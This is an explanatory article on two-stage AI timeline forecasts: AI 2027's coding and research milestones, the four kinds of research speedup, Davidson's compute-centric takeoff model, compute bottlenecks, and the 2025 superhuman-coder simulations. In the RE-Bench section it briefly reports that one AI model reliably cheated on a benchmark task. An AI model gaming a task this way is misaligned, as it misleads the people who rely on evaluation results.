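# Two-stage AI timeline models, in which automated research finds the missing insights

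## How a two-stage forecast works

Forecasts of human-level AI estimate when machines will be able to do nearly all the intellectual work people do. Today's leading systems are large language models, networks that learn first to predict text and then, through trial and reward, to carry out tasks. They have improved for years as companies gave them more computing power and better algorithms. Researchers disagree about whether continuing this way will be enough, so a forecast has two branches. In one branch, current methods are enough, and the open question is how soon companies can improve them sufficiently. In the other, called the new-paradigm branch, current methods would never reach human level without at least one missing insight, however much computing power they got.

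A two-stage forecast also accounts for the automation of research. The forecaster first estimates when AI will take over some part of AI research, usually the coding, and then models the remaining research as going faster. A widely read example is AI 2027, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in April 2025. The group has since revised the models behind it several times.

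### Why a missing insight means delay

In AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo, AI 2027's lead author, discussed what current AI methods might be missing. He was unimpressed by most of their alleged limits, but two seemed plausible to him. One is in continual learning, the ability to keep learning after training, as an employee does on the job. The other is in data efficiency, the ability to learn from few examples. He thought human-level performance on both might be only a few years away, but said he did not know.

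In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, the blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write AI 2027, roughly estimated how long such an idea might take to arrive, based on the age of earlier breakthroughs. He used Lindy's law, a rule of thumb by which the expected remaining wait equals the time that has already passed. The transformer, the network design behind language models, was nine years old when he wrote, and modern deep learning was sixteen. His median wait for another advance of the same size is therefore nine or sixteen years, with a one-in-four chance of getting it within three or five. These figures match a common form of the rule, in which, if a years have passed, the chance of waiting more than t further years is a/(a + t). The same formula gives a one-in-four chance that the next transformer-sized idea takes more than 27 years. The evidence is thin, since the estimate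 depends heavily on which past discovery the missing one resembles. Alexander nonetheless considered his figures an upper bound, partly because AI systems will help with the search.

A forecaster who expects automated research treats the new-paradigm branch as delayed rather than closed, because the missing insight would come from research. If AI speeds up research before anyone has found the insight, it arrives sooner than it would have at the human pace. Kokotajlo made this argument, expecting new paradigms to follow soon after automation dramatically accelerated AI research.

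His argument depends on current methods being good enough to automate research, even if they are not good enough for human-level AI. He thought they might be able to automate it because a company could work around their weaknesses. It could make up for poor data efficiency by pooling the lessons of all its deployed agents, and for the lack of continual learning by updating its models often and giving them large stores of files. This is a judgement about how far engineering can substitute for the missing idea, not an experimental result.

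### The two stages and their milestones

Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland divide AI research into two kinds of work. One is choosing experiments and interpreting the results, and the other is implementing the experiments, which means writing, running and monitoring the code. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) expected AI to take over implementation first, because code is plentiful as training data and easy to check. Research taste is skill at choosing directions and experiments and learning from the results. Nobody has a test suite for it comparable to the ones that show whether a program runs.

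Stage one of the forecast ends when AI reaches a coding milestone, originally the superhuman coder (SC). Under the definition in Lifland and Jurkovic's *Timelines Forecast* (2025), an AI company has an SC when it can use 5% of its computing power to run thirty times as many agents as it has human research engineers, with each agent finishing coding tasks thirty times as fast as the company's best engineer. The AI Futures Project later moved to a weaker milestone, the Automated Coder (AC), which doesn't require thirtyfold numbers or speed. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) places the AC at the point where a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

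Stage two covers the remaining research. Its main milestone is the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which fully automates AI research and matches the best human researcher's taste. In AI 2027, SAR also had to meet the thirtyfold requirements on speed and numbers, which the AI Futures Model drops. The AI Futures Model has a third stage that starts at SAR, when AI improves itself without human researchers. The division between the second and third stages matters less for the question of a missing insight, since the insight could come before or after SAR.

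Forecasters date stage one by extending a trend, and they have usually chosen the time horizon, a measure from the evaluation organisation METR. It is the length of task an AI can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. An AI with an 80% time horizon of one hour succeeds on 80% of tasks that take a skilled human an hour. Nobody knows what horizon amounts to full automation of coding, and Lifland's 80% interval for the horizon a superhuman coder would need ran from one month to 1,200 years. Partly for this reason, the AI Futures Project now puts most weight on a different trend, the speedup that engineers already get from AI.

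### Two uses of computing power

Effective compute measures progress in hardware and algorithms on one scale. It is the computing power a company uses to train a model, multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. In an example from METR (2025), a later model uses twice the compute, and its algorithms need half as much for the same performance, so effective compute increases fourfold. A team with the older algorithms, and about three months to adapt them, would have needed four times the older model's compute to match the newer model. The comparison depends on an agreed measure of performance, and no single benchmark provides one for models of very different ability.

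Experiment compute is the computing power researchers have for testing ideas, rather than for training the company's next flagship model. In the typical month that Kokotajlo and Lifland describe, the big training run takes most of the company's machines and several teams share the rest. The teams debug an idea at tiny scale, test it in a small training run, and scale up only the ideas that work. Faster coders shorten the programming in this cycle but do not add machines. AI researchers interviewed for *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* named compute for large experiments and the time experiments take to run among the likely bottlenecks. Small tests cannot always replace large ones, because some algorithms work at large scale but fail at small scale. Better research taste eases the compute shortage in a way that faster coding cannot. In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland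 on AI 2027*, Lifland said his group treats taste as a multiplier on experiments, so a researcher with five times better taste gets five times the value from the same machines.

### Four speedups

In 2026 Anthropic reported a fourfold gain in productivity from its Mythos Preview model but did not make clear what had become four times faster. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* showed how much the implications of the gain depend on the answer. Terms like "uplift" or "acceleration" can refer to at least four different quantities.

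Coding uplift is how many times faster AI makes the coding work of engineers at an AI company. The amount of code they produce is a poor measure of it. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, pointed out that this does not mean they did eight times as much research. He calculated that coding agents have nonetheless more than doubled a researcher's total output, if the new code is as good as the old and no more verbose. Others at METR disagree.

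Labour uplift covers all the work of researchers and engineers, including meetings, reading and thinking. Redwood Research defines it as the number X for which a company would be equally happy to keep its AI tools or to give them up and have every technical employee work X times as fast. Having X times as many employees is worth considerably less than having the same employees work X times as fast, so a survey question that doesn't specify speed or headcount can produce almost any number.

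The software multiplier, which AI 2027 called the AI R&D progress multiplier, is how many times faster algorithms improve because of AI. If one week of research with AI achieves what five weeks would without it, the multiplier is 5. It is normally smaller than the labour uplift, because experiment compute has not grown as much as labour. Redwood Research approximates it as (labour uplift)^0.55 × (increase in experiment compute)^0.45. With compute unchanged, a labour uplift of 4 gives a multiplier of about 2.15. The labour exponent is a judgement, and Redwood Research also considers 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible, which would put the multiplier between 1.5 and 2.6. Kokotajlo and Lifland used a breakdown of the research cycle to guess that coding a hundred times faster would make research only about five times faster.

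Overall pace is the rate at which AI capabilities improve from algorithms and computing power together, relative to the past. AI labour speeds up algorithmic progress immediately, while the growth of training compute depends on chips, buildings and money. Redwood Research attributes about two thirds of progress to algorithms, so a software multiplier of 2.15 raises the overall pace to (2/3 × 2.15) + 1/3, or roughly 1.75. Doubling the overall pace would take a labour uplift of about 5.3. Overall pace also compares two dates, between which a company may have hired people and bought chips, whereas the other three quantities compare research with AI to research without it at the same moment. In November, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) relayed METR's finding that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier,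 which is a measure of overall pace.

The same AI tools can therefore yield four quite different numbers. In mid-2026 Kokotajlo put coding uplift at 2, drawing in part on a private estimate of 1.7 for labour uplift. Redwood Research's constants turn that 1.7 into the last two rows:

| Speedup | What goes faster | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Coding uplift | Engineers' coding work | 2 |
| Labour uplift | All work of researchers and engineers | 1.7 |
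| Software multiplier | Improvement of algorithms | 1.34 |
| Overall pace | Improvement of AI from algorithms and compute | 1.23 |

### Diminishing returns

Research on algorithms gets harder as it goes on, because researchers pick the easy improvements first. In the AI Futures Model, research effort accumulates into a stock, and each tenfold gain in the efficiency of algorithms takes a fixed number of tenfold increases in that stock. Suppose effort has been growing at a steady rate and AI then permanently doubles it. Algorithms improve twice as fast at first, but as the stock catches up with the new level of effort, its percentage growth falls back to the old rate, and efficiency growth falls with it. The lasting effect is a one-time lead equal to the time effort would have taken to double without AI. As an extreme case, Lifland said on AXRP that an AI that could speed up today's research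 a millionfold would make very little progress if algorithms were already near the limit of efficiency. The first AI 2027 timelines model mistakenly treated a lasting twofold speedup in research as lasting twofold progress. Correcting this helped push back the dates in the group's later forecasts.

### The basic formula

Even with diminishing returns, a forecaster can easily calculate how long one defined piece of research will take by first measuring it in human-pace years. These are the years that human researchers would need without AI help, starting from the same state of knowledge. This count already includes the growing difficulty of the work, so the forecaster only has to divide it by the speedup. In Lifland's example on AXRP, a gap of three human-pace years takes three fifths of a year when research is five times as fast.

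Now let a missing insight need W human-pace years from today. Stage one ends after T years, during which research proceeds at the human pace, and from then on it runs m times faster. At the end of stage one, W − T human-pace years of work remain, and they take (W − T)/m calendar years. The total wait is

T + (W − T)/m

as long as W is larger than T. If it is not, people find the insight before the automation arrives. For an insight that needs 20 human-pace years, the waits come out as follows:

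| m | Wait if T = 2 | Wait if T = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no speedup) | 20 years | 20 years |
| 1.5 | 14 years | 15 years |
| 5 | 5.6 years | 8 years |
| 10 | 3.8 years | 6.5 years |

Raising m from 1.5 to 5 shortens the wait by 8.4 years when T is 2. Raising it from 5 to 10 cuts only another 1.8 years, and an infinite speedup would cut only 1.8 more, leaving the two years of stage one. The speedup reduces the time needed after stage one by a fraction 1 − 1/m, which is half at m = 2, 80% at m = 5 and 90% at m = 10. Beyond a moderate m, the wait therefore depends mainly on when stage one ends. Each year's delay in automating the research adds 0.8 years to the wait at m = 5, but only a third of a year at m = 1.5.

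The difficulty of the insight also matters less than one might expect. If it needed 40 human-pace years instead of 20, the wait at m = 10 and T = 2 would rise from 3.8 years to 5.8. Someone who accepts a large m can badly misjudge how hard the insight is and still predict roughly the right decade.

The software multiplier is the natural choice for m among the four speedups. Overall pace includes the growth of training compute, which does not supply the missing idea in the new-paradigm branch. Coding uplift greatly overstates the speedup in research. With Kokotajlo and Lifland's guess for the superhuman coder, a forecaster would get a wait of 2.2 years using the hundredfold gain in coding, but 5.6 years using the fivefold gain in research.

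Even the software multiplier, m, fits only if it applies to insights as well as to coding. It is an average over everything that improves algorithms, and much of that is engineering, such as tuning, debugging and making a known method run faster. Inventing a new kind of learning algorithm may depend far more on having the right idea than on the number of experiments. If so, m could be 5 for research as a whole but close to 1 for the insights the forecast depends on.

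The formula also sets m to 1 during stage one and holds it constant afterwards. But AI already speeds up research a little, and Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated that m would climb from 5 at the superhuman coder to 2,000 at superintelligence, an AI far better than the best humans at every cognitive task. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, a critique of the scenario, added up their estimates and found well over a century of human-pace research, which the rising multipliers compress into about a year at the median. When m varies, the wait ends once m, summed over time, reaches W human-pace years. A rising m therefore shortens the wait, while a falling m, caused for example by a shortage of experiment compute, lengthens it.

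Finally, T has to be a date that current methods can reach without the insight. Kokotajlo and Lifland judged that most barriers that would prevent a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 would also prevent a superhuman coder. If so, an AI that has mastered coding probably faces few further barriers to becoming a superhuman researcher. But a real gap in current methods could then appear early, with coding systems that keep improving but never fully replace engineers. Human researchers would have to find the insight before stage one could end, and the wait in the example would be close to the full 20 years, minus any time those coding systems had saved.

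## Growth models that start from training compute

The formula for the wait takes as given the year stage one ends and the speedup afterwards. Growth models try to derive both from the computing power needed to train human-level AI. A forecaster estimates that requirement, works out how fast companies are approaching it, and accounts for how AI below human level speeds up their progress.

### Cotra's requirement and Davidson's feedback

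Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, used the human brain to estimate how much computation it would take to train transformative AI (TAI), and then estimated when a developer could afford that much. Her median was 2050, which she revised to 2040 two years later. In her model, computation got cheaper and algorithms improved, but AI did not speed up research, so building a system just short of the requirement did not make TAI arrive any sooner.

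Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, kept Cotra's requirement and added the feedback. He measured progress by the share of cognitive tasks that AI could readily automate, weighting each task by its economic value in 2020. A task counts as readily automatable if AI can do it, companies could adapt their workflows within a year, and there are enough chips to run AI in place of everyone now doing the task. He wanted to know how long AI would take to go from 20% of tasks to all of them.

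To estimate the compute required for all tasks, Davidson imagined giving experts in 2020 a huge amount of computing power and a few years to experiment with it. He then asked how much they would have needed to train an AI that could do every cognitive task. His best guess was 10^36 FLOP (floating-point operations, the single arithmetic steps a chip performs). The largest training run he mentions used 3 × 10^24, about 300 billion times less. His model treats better algorithms only as a way of getting more effective compute from the same chips. It therefore has no new-paradigm branch and assumes that, with enough compute, the ideas of 2020 would always have sufficed.

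For 20% of tasks, Davidson's best guess was 10^32 FLOP, which leaves a gap of a factor of 10,000 in effective compute. He acknowledged that the evidence for that factor is weak. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times bigger than GPT-2's, and he guessed that two more improvements of that size might close the gap, which implies a factor of about 100,000. Comparisons of brain size and IQ among humans suggested a factor of 100 or less. He considered any factor from 10 to 100,000,000 plausible.

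### How automated tasks speed up research

Effective compute in the largest training run is the product of algorithmic efficiency, computation per dollar, and dollars spent. Davidson predicts the first two using production functions, which are formulas for how much output a given mix of inputs yields. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, a mathematical summary of his model, has one each for software research, hardware research, and the production of goods and services. The inputs are human labour, effective compute for running AI workers, and capital, except that software research uses compute for experiments instead of capital.

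Experiment compute aside, if AI takes over half of all research tasks, the human researchers move to the other half, which then has twice as many of them per task. If AI does its half at least as well as they did, total output doubles. Output can grow further if AI does much more of its tasks than people ever did, but the tasks that humans still do limit the gain. With a share x of tasks automated, output rises by a factor of at least 1/(1 − x). Under Davidson's best guess for the strength of the bottleneck, the maximum is the cube of that number. Automating 20% of tasks therefore multiplies research output by 1.25 to 1.95, automating half by 2 to 8, and automating three quarters by 4 to 64.

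Davidson's model then converts research output into better algorithms. From historical data, he estimated that algorithmic efficiency doubles about 1.25 times for each doubling of cumulative spending on software research. He expected that cumulative spending to grow by 25% a year once investors took AI seriously, so efficiency would grow by 31% a year and double roughly every 2.2 years. Both growth rates are continuous.

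One pass of the loop can start when AI reaches 20% of tasks. Take a boost to research of 1.56, midway between the minimum and the maximum on a logarithmic scale, and apply it to both kinds of research. Spending on chips keeps its old pace, a doubling every three years:

| Component of effective compute | Yearly growth without AI's help | With 20% of tasks automated |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency of algorithms | 31% | 48% |
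| Computation per dollar | 23% | 36% |
| Spending on chips | 23% | 23% |
| Effective compute | 77% (a factor of 2.2) | 107% (a factor of 2.9) |

The software multiplier is 1.56 here, but the overall pace rises only by a factor of 1.4, because funding doesn't arrive any faster. If each tenfold increase in effective compute automates another 20% of tasks, AI reaches 29% of tasks by the end of the year instead of 27%. That difference carries into the next pass, which starts with a boost of 2.0. In a full simulation the gains are somewhat smaller at first, since new chip designs take time to reach the factories and faster research reaches diminishing returns sooner.

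In this model, automation arrives gradually, so there is no sharp line between the two stages. The multiplier m starts barely above 1 and rises with every pass, rather than jumping from 1 to 5 in a single year. It rises fastest near the end, when few human tasks are left to slow research down.

### What the feedback does to the dates

In Davidson's full model, AI took about 12 years to go from 20% of tasks to all of them with human investment alone, and about 5 years when AI also did part of the research and raised economic output. Across 10,000 simulations with varying inputs, the median was 3 years, with one run in ten under 0.8 years and one in ten over 12.5. His personal estimate was also 3 years, but with a longer tail, because he expected deployment delays that the model leaves out.

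The effect on the date of full automation is smaller. With a requirement of 10^36 FLOP, Cotra's framework gives 2050 and Davidson's gives 2044. Davidson attributed about six years of the difference to help from AI that is not yet human-level and two to faster growth in spending, partly offset by other changes. A requirement a thousand times higher pushes Cotra's date back by 12 years but Davidson's by only 6. This resembles the result from the basic formula, where doubling the difficulty of an insight added only two years to the wait. But Davidson also assumed a wider gap for the harder case, which shortens the delay because, for a given final requirement, AI becomes useful for research earlier when the gap is wider.

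His dates also depend on whether a system can make up for too little training by thinking longer, for example by generating a hundred answers and choosing the best. Including this in the model brought the best guess forward by about five years, to roughly 2040. The simulations gave a median of 2043 using Cotra's wide distribution for the requirement. Using a different distribution, centred on 10^31 FLOP, moved the median to 2033, a larger change than the whole feedback loop makes.

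Davidson called the model's investment assumptions "hacky". He didn't model why anyone would spend money on AI. He assumed that the world would "wake up" when AI could automate about 6% of tasks, and that spending would then grow at rates he took partly from wartime munitions and the space programme.

*GATE* (2025), a model from the research institute Epoch AI, replaces this assumption by making investment an outcome of the model, with extra costs for expanding too quickly. It keeps the link between compute and automation, and the diminishing returns to research. As Epoch AI described it, the compute for training and the compute for running a model together determine which tasks AI can take over and how cheaply. "Digital workers" then add to economic output, and part of that output pays for more chips and more research. This is an important channel of feedback, but it is slower than AI improving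 its own algorithms directly, since someone has to earn the money and build the data centres. The model's median settings nonetheless give 2034 as the year of full automation.

Newer data have moved the forecast from Davidson's framework in the same direction, to the late 2020s or early 2030s, mainly because his growth rates were low. He initially had algorithms doubling in efficiency every 2.5 years, a choice he called conservative. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that efficiency triples every year, and that training compute grows four to five times a year. Together, these rates make effective compute grow about 13-fold a year. Starting from 3 × 10^24 FLOP in 2023, a developer would reach Davidson's threshold for 20% of tasks around 2030 and his threshold for all tasks around 2033, without any help from AI. If AI's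 help shortens the time between the two thresholds by the factor of 2.5 that he found, the second date becomes 2031. A requirement of 10^31 FLOP for all tasks would bring it to 2029. These dates assume that training compute keeps growing at the same rate, which a lack of power or capital may make difficult.

### How much labour can do without more compute

All these models need an assumption about what happens when AI labour becomes abundant and experiment compute does not. Economists usually describe such cases with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

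Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of algorithmic progress, K is experiment compute, L is research labour and α is the weight on compute. The parameter ρ measures how well one input can replace the other. If ρ is negative, the inputs are complements. As L goes to infinity, its term then shrinks to zero and Y approaches a ceiling of α^(1/ρ). There is no ceiling if ρ is zero or above. Economists often report the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), instead. The inputs are complements if σ is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1. Redwood Research's formula with the exponents 0.55 and 0.45 is the case of ρ = 0 with slightly more weight on labour.

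Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Davidson, gives the ceilings for several values of ρ, with equal weights on both inputs. The same formula shows what a finite increase in labour would do before diminishing returns set in:

| ρ | σ | Software multiplier with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
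| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 6 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.15 | 0.87 | 2.9 | 13 | 102 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | none |
| 0.61 | 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 | none |

The ceilings differ enormously, but the values in the column for tenfold labour are similar. Estimating whether AI research could become a hundred times faster therefore requires knowing ρ quite precisely. The value of ρ matters much less for a multiplier of 2 or 3, and by the basic formula a multiplier of 2 already halves the time left after stage one.

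Sceptics of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves its own algorithms faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips, start from estimates of ρ in the rest of the economy. These range from −1.2 to −0.15. If the estimate for American manufacturing, about −0.4, also held for AI research, that research could never go more than six times as fast on today's chips.

Davidson had several objections to borrowing these numbers. Economists estimate ρ from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by perhaps a factor of two, but the argument works only if the estimate holds over many factors of ten. Their data also show the effect of adding workers, not of making workers smarter or faster. And AI researchers can test an idea at a thousandth of the scale or stop a bad experiment early, which has no equivalent in a washing machine factory.

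After talking to AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited expert labour, he also thought a ceiling below 10 was implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible, so he chose a ρ between −0.2 and 0. Because he chose ρ to fit his judgement about the ceiling, the resulting ceiling is not evidence for that judgement. He conceded that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling.

Another problem with reading the ceiling as a fact about chips is that it depends on how short of labour a company is at the start, which the choice of equal weights hides. Suppose a company has today's compute but only one researcher, who thinks ten times slower than normal. If it applied the formula to itself with ρ = −0.5 and equal weights, it would conclude that no amount of talent could make it more than four times as fast. Real companies with the same compute and far more people are clearly much more than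 four times as fast as this one.

### Estimates from the AI companies themselves

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure directly how well compute substitutes for researchers at AI companies. They collected 27 company-years of data on wages, headcounts, chip rental prices and training compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over this period. If the two are good substitutes, companies should have used a lot more compute per researcher as a result.

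By this test, researchers and compute are very good substitutes, with a σ of 2.58. But companies also need more compute per experiment as their best models grow. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version that replaces raw compute with the number of experiments a company can run near the size of its largest model. These experiments became more expensive over time. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

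The two results have opposite implications for explosive progress. In Whitfill and Wu's model, AI that can replace human researchers leads to explosive progress under substitution if research returns are high enough. Under complementarity, it does so only if ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve, to the point where a fixed team of human researchers could have caused explosive progress without AI. Whitfill and Wu considered that fairly implausible.

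The available data don't show which version is right. Companies don't publish how much compute they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always one third of training compute, a ratio from a press report on OpenAI in 2024. Under that assumption, the number of frontier-sized experiments is the same for every company in every year, so the second version estimates the effect of an input that never varies. The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of the regression, which helps explain why the fit is almost perfect. Whitfill and Wu warned that this estimate "could be badly wrong". The first version has better data, but its result also depends heavily on method. When compute is priced differently, σ drops from 2.58 to 0.89, which is just low enough to make the inputs complements and implies a ceiling of about 325 if the weights are equal.

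Davidson's note contains a separate argument against the second version. Training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of frontier-sized experiments the world can run has fallen sharply in ten years. If these experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but Davidson saw no sign of that. This is good evidence against strict complementarity but weaker evidence against a milder bottleneck, because companies hired many more researchers in the same years, who may have made up for some of the loss.

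He concluded that compute probably won't stop an intelligence explosion early on but could well do so after a few factors of ten of progress. Within his range for ρ, the exact value matters little while research labour is 10 to 1,000 times what humans alone supply, but it matters a great deal from about 100,000 times. He estimated a 10–40% chance of a 100,000-fold gain in effective compute within a year on fixed hardware.

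### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the evidence on substitution inconclusive. They ask how strong the whole feedback loop must be for progress to keep accelerating with no further growth in staff or chips. In this loop, more research effort improves algorithms, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI adds to research effort. Each link has an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when the previous one rises by 1%. Progress keeps accelerating if the product of the three elasticities exceeds 1.

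They could roughly estimate two of the links. Research inputs and algorithmic efficiency have both been tripling each year, so the first elasticity is about 1. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Multiplying effective compute by e (about 2.7) raises the score by about 6.5 points. For the loop to close, those 6.5 points must also multiply research effort by e, or raise it by about 15% per point.

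The third link is the most uncertain. The authors roughly estimated it from the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported from Mythos Preview in a survey, and the 16 points the index had risen since coding agents appeared in early 2025. A factor of 4 over 16 points is about 9% per point, well under the threshold. They thought the true figure was lower, because the survey probably overstates the uplift and labour is only one input to research. Redwood Research converts a fourfold labour uplift into a software multiplier of 2.15, which would lower the figure to about 5% per point. But 9% is an average over a period when AI's usefulness to researchers was rising quickly, so the latest models may well contribute more per point than the first ones did.

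A feedback loop below the threshold still speeds up algorithmic progress. In the same equations, if human and compute inputs keep growing at their old rates, feedback of strength s multiplies the long-run growth rate of algorithms by 1/(1 − s). At 9% per point, s is a little under 0.6 and algorithms improve about 2.3 times as fast as they would without feedback. At 5%, the factor is about 1.5. A two-stage forecast needs only a multiplier of this kind, not an explosion, but a forecast that relies on a multiplier of 10 or more would need a much stronger loop than these figures imply.

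In a note on the paper, METR (2026) called the calibration "very loose". Its researchers listed several reasons an acceleration might fizzle out, including shortages of data and experiment compute. They found none of the evidence overwhelming and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

The answer depends largely on which bottleneck a modeller includes. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves out experiment compute and focuses on the tasks that only humans can do. In this model, progress lets each unit of compute do more research and also shrinks the share of human-only tasks. Because the tasks are complements, running more copies of an AI helps less and less unless the AI also learns to do the remaining tasks.

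Training compute may also be a bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that many past improvements in algorithms helped large models far more than small ones. In the extreme case they describe, better algorithms are useless until a training run is big enough to use them, so automated researchers could find years' worth of improvements in a few months and then have to wait for the chips. But researchers may have found algorithms suited to ever larger runs because their companies were building up to such runs. With a fixed supply of chips, they would have had reason to look for different algorithms.

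## The 2025 simulations of the superhuman coder

The growth models start from the compute that human-level AI might need, while the forecast published with AI 2027 in April 2025 starts from the coding tasks that AI could already do. Lifland and Jurkovic used two methods to estimate how long AI would take to progress from those tasks to the superhuman coder, and assumed that AI would speed up research along the way. Forecasters from the company FutureSearch applied the second method using their own estimates.

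A superhuman coder (SC) has to handle coding tasks from any researcher's field, but it doesn't have to choose the experiments. Its definition measures the thirtyfold speed by finished tasks, so an AI that makes fewer false starts than an engineer can reach it without thinking thirty times as fast. Lifland and Jurkovic expected the first SC to have at least the research taste of a median researcher at a leading company, but the definition doesn't require this.

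### Extending the time-horizon trend

The first method starts from 15 minutes, the 80% time horizon METR measured for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR found that horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, and about every three and a half months from 2024 on, though the faster rate was based on few data points. Lifland and Jurkovic settled on a doubling time of 4.5 months.

They disagreed far more about the horizon a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic's median was 1.5 months of working time and Lifland's was ten years. Lifland thought six months would be enough if the horizon were measured on real work and timed with the best engineers. He required a much longer horizon on METR's scale because METR's tasks give clearer feedback than real work and the people METR timed were mostly new to the code.

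Lifland and Jurkovic were also uncertain about the shape of the trend. Lifland gave a 45% chance to a constant doubling time, 45% to doublings that each take 10% less time than the one before, and 10% to doublings that each take 10% more. Jurkovic's figures were 50%, 40% and 10%. The argument for shrinking doubling times is that an AI able to complete a one-month project already has most of the planning and error-correcting skills that a two-month project needs. Lifland later said on AXRP that he gave the two main options similar weight because, although he had believed doubling times would shrink, he knew of little data to support this and other people disagreed.

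The wait depends heavily on whether the doubling time stays constant or shrinks. At the median estimates, Jurkovic's requirement is ten doublings away from 15 minutes, and Lifland's is a little over sixteen, which makes it about eighty times as long. With a constant doubling time, these take 45 and 73 months. With shrinking doubling times, they take 29 and 37 months, so Lifland's longer requirement adds only eight months. The simulation then added about four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtracted about one because companies have better models internally than the ones they release. AI's help with research shortened the wait further, and Lifland's median for this method was August 2027.

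### Adding up the gaps after RE-Bench

Lifland put more weight on the second method, which lists the obstacles separately instead of accounting for them with a very long time horizon. It starts from RE-Bench, a METR benchmark of realistic AI research tasks, such as making a piece of training code run faster. People working for eight hours had a median score of 0.66, and the best AI in early 2025 scored roughly 0.6. Lifland and Jurkovic used five of the seven tasks, dropping one because a model could succeed by luck and another because Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated on it. They considered the benchmark saturated at a score of 1.5, about what they thought the best human could average.

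An AI that saturates RE-Bench can do well-specified tasks of about eight hours, with a score to check its work against. The forecasters then estimated how many months of progress, at the pace of 2024, separated this AI from an SC. Each step keeps the requirements of the previous ones:

| Gap | What the AI must also do | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Complete month-long projects | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
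| Engineering complexity | Change over 20,000 lines in a codebase of 500,000 | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Feedback loops | Work from a vague description, without supplied tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Parallel projects | Handle several codebases that interact | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Specialization | Work on an AI company's actual projects | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | Reach the thirtyfold numbers and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
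| Other | Overcome anything not on the list | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of medians | | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The median of the total is higher than the sum of the medians because each estimate has a long upper tail and the simulation assumes that a gap is more likely to be large if the others are. Lifland's 80% interval for the feedback gap, for example, ran from 0.8 to 45 months. He used a language model to combine his guesses about how much progress it would take to replace automatic scoring, how far that would go towards handling truly vague tasks, and how much of the work earlier steps would already have done.

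The forecasters also produced an overall judgement that allowed for things outside both methods, such as geopolitics and the economy. Their medians for the arrival of an SC, with 80% intervals, were:

| | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon method | 2027 (2025–2039) | 2027 (2025–2033) | none |
| Gaps method | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025–2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
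| Overall judgement | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026–2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

AI 2027 has the superhuman coder arriving in March 2027, earlier than any of the overall medians, although 2027 was among the most likely single years in every simulation. On AXRP, Lifland said that the timelines and takeoff forecasts mainly explained the team's reasoning. Moving the story to a later year would have required a lot of rewriting, so the team changed it little as the numbers came in.

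### Why FutureSearch expected a later date

FutureSearch accepted the structure of the gaps method and roughly agreed about when AI would saturate RE-Bench. Its forecasters estimated a smaller time-horizon gap than Lifland did. FutureSearch's Dan Schwarz traced most of the difference in forecasts to four of the later gaps, which together added 39 months to the average of Lifland's and Jurkovic's estimates.

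Feedback added the most time, 14 months. Developers train coding models on tasks with a quick check, such as a program's tests. For a project that takes a person six months and has no such check, Schwarz found it hard to imagine developing an AI in much less than six months, because people would need about that long to produce examples or verify results. Large codebases added another 8 months. Lifland and Jurkovic had assumed that the number of lines an AI can handle would also double regularly, but FutureSearch thought that very large changes were different in kind and might need a new training method.

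Both objections concern missing insights that would have to come before the SC, where the large speedup that follows it cannot help.

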